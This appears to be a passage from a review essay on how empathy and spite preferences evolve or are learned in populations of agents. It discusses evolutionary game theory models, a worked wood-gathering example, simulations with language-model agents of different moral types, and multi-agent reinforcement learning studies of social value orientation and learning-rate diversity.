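These results depend heavily on the chosen costs. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost per number to roughly the smallest value at which the population almost always converged on agents with a single weight. That value was 100 or 200 times the cost of responding to partners, which they concede might look unrealistically large. In its defense, they distinguish the fixed cost of developing a general way to decide from the repeated cost of learning a rule for every context. At a lower cost per number, populations could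 alternate between selfish responders and fixed-effort agents.

Higher costs didn't always make agents better off, either. With k = 0.5 and −0.5 and a cost of 0.0015 per number, all populations evolved a nonzero weight. When up to 70 percent of games were competitive, this cost gave the highest total payoff of any tested. At 90 percent, it gave nearly the lowest because agents had become spiteful.

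Penalising complexity also affects the secret handshake, in which newcomers imitate the residents but cooperate among themselves. If complexity carries no penalty, Dekel and colleagues' theory implies that such newcomers make any inefficient population unstable when preferences are visible and any utility function is possible. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that recognising and imitating others is more complex than always acting the same way. They prove that the fixed selfish effort withstands such newcomers in a single game, but only conjecture that it does so across several games.

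### Coexistence and competition

In Bester and Güth's game, selection favors a positive weight on the other agent's payoff where efforts reinforce each other and a negative weight where they compete, as Chen and Wang would expect from their hypothesis about shared and opposed fortunes. Counter-empathy also benefits the agent that has it, rather than being just a harmful by-product, because rivals hold back when they can see that an agent is spiteful.

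Spite can be stable even though every member of the group would earn more if all were selfish. Chen and Wang's claim that counter-empathy plays an essential role in evolution is true of the individual that has it in a competitive game, but it doesn't follow that counter-empathy benefits the species.

Theory also shows that shared success is not enough for empathy. The sign of the stable weight depends on how a partner reacts to more effort, and a partner may react to help by doing less. Suppose two campers gather wood for one fire. If G = x + y is the total, let each camper's payoff be

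G − G²/2 − x²/2,

so both benefit equally from the fire and each bears the cost of its own work. Their success is as closely linked as in Chen and Wang's hunting group. But an agent with weight λ gathers

x = (1 + λ)(1 − y)/(2 + λ),

which falls as its partner gathers more. Setting λ equal to the slope of this reaction gives λ² + 3λ + 1 = 0, and the stable weight is about −0.38. A visibly spiteful camper gathers less, and its partner gathers more to keep the fire going. Two spiteful campers each earn 0.362, compared with 0.389 for two selfish ones.

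In the game of effort, a positive k means both that effort helps the partner and that the partner responds with more effort, so the game doesn't separate these two effects. Economists call actions strategic complements when more from one player leads the other to do more, and strategic substitutes when it leads the other to do less. In Bester and Güth's paper, the outcome already depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes, and DiGiovanni and colleagues cite later work that extends this to a broad class of games. Possajennikov adds that a game's classification can itself depend on the preferences that have evolved, so material payoffs alone don't always determine it.

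Chen and Wang's formula is further from the theory than their hypothesis is. Two agents with the same weight earn equal payoffs in any of these symmetric games, so the similarity rule sets λ to 1 for the cooperative hunters, the competing hunters and the campers, whereas the theory gives 0.33, −0.2 and −0.38 respectively.

*Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) supports their suggestion that empathy and counter-empathy develop together. In the paper's model of a conflict between two groups, altruism towards one's own group and spite towards the other can be stable together. More than one combination is stable, and more altruism can offset less spite. A group could therefore fight equally hard out of loyalty or hostility, and an observer could not tell which from the fighting alone.

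### Selection among simulated agents

Simulations of selection can include hunger, death and offspring, but their results depend on how researchers define each type of agent. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) followed populations of 100 agents for 1,000 iterations. Among agents that could not learn, the most self-sacrificing died more often and reproduced less, and the most sacrificial behaviour disappeared. The non-learning agents' average scores ended at −0.45 for courage and −0.28 for generosity.

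*Why Are We Moral?* reports the opposite result, that selection worked strongly against selfishness. Each language-model agent had one of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their relatives, reciprocal agents about those who shared their moral concern, and universal agents about everyone. Children inherited their parents' type exactly. Across 20 runs in four settings, the universal and reciprocal types survived most reliably.

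The design puts selfish agents at a disadvantage from the start. Newborns have very little health and usually need food from a parent to survive, but the researchers define selfish agents as giving their offspring no care after reproducing. Some of their failure may therefore be due to starving children rather than a lack of cooperation. The kin-focused type makes a better comparison, since it feeds its children but treats outsiders only as a means to its own ends. Selfish agents also tended to harm their own type, which the researchers call self-purging.

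The researchers also varied whether agents could see each other's moral types or had to infer them from behaviour, and whether they had one or two rounds to talk and share food before each action. The winning type changed with the setting, which the researchers attribute to the effort of judging others. Universal agents avoid this effort because they don't need to know whom they are helping. In the theory above, by contrast, an agent's concern for others can benefit the agent only if they respond to that concern.

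With an average of five runs per setting, the order of the leading types is uncertain. The runs also had no mutation, so they show which types survived from a given starting mix, but not whether the winners could resist new exploiters. None of the four types was spiteful. A selfish agent could rob or fight, but it did not value others' losses for their own sake.

### Learning beside agents with other preferences

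Other researchers mix preferences within a population but let agents learn instead of reproduce. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gave agents different social value orientations and trained them in two simulated worlds where their interests partly conflicted. Agents with different orientations behaved in clearly different ways. Those trained in mixed populations also learned policies that performed well in a wider range of situations than the policies of agents trained in populations with a single orientation.

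Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that agents with different social value orientations behaved differently across several kinds of social dilemma. They also trained agents to respond as well as possible to a diverse set of partners. In some situations, these agents did better with partners they had never met.

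In both studies, diversity gives an agent practice with many kinds of partner. Baker's randomised preferences served a related purpose during training, and the agents could drop them afterwards. But this practice doesn't make empathy a successful preference. The best response to an unconditionally generous partner may be to exploit it, so an agent that has learned from a mixed population may also have become better at exploiting such partners. To find out which weights would last, researchers would have to compare what agents with different weights earn in the same population, and then copy the successful ones.

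Diversity in learning rates, rather than in preferences, can also promote cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies agents whose strategies have one setting for how readily they reciprocate and another for how readily they forgive. Each agent adjusts both settings by following its own gradient. When all agents learned at a rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When the agents' rates were instead drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.39, which keeps the average at 0.2, the population converged on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Payoffs were then close to the best the group could achieve.

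Agents with the same strategy but different learning rates change by different amounts at each step. The populations also pass through a phase in which every agent forgives as little as possible and only its readiness to reciprocate changes. McKee and colleagues used different games and a different kind of learning, so the benefit they found in mixed populations may have a different cause. But a population with varied empathy weights also has agents that behave and change in different ways. A control group with equal weights and some other source of variety would show how much of the benefit comes from the preferences themselves.
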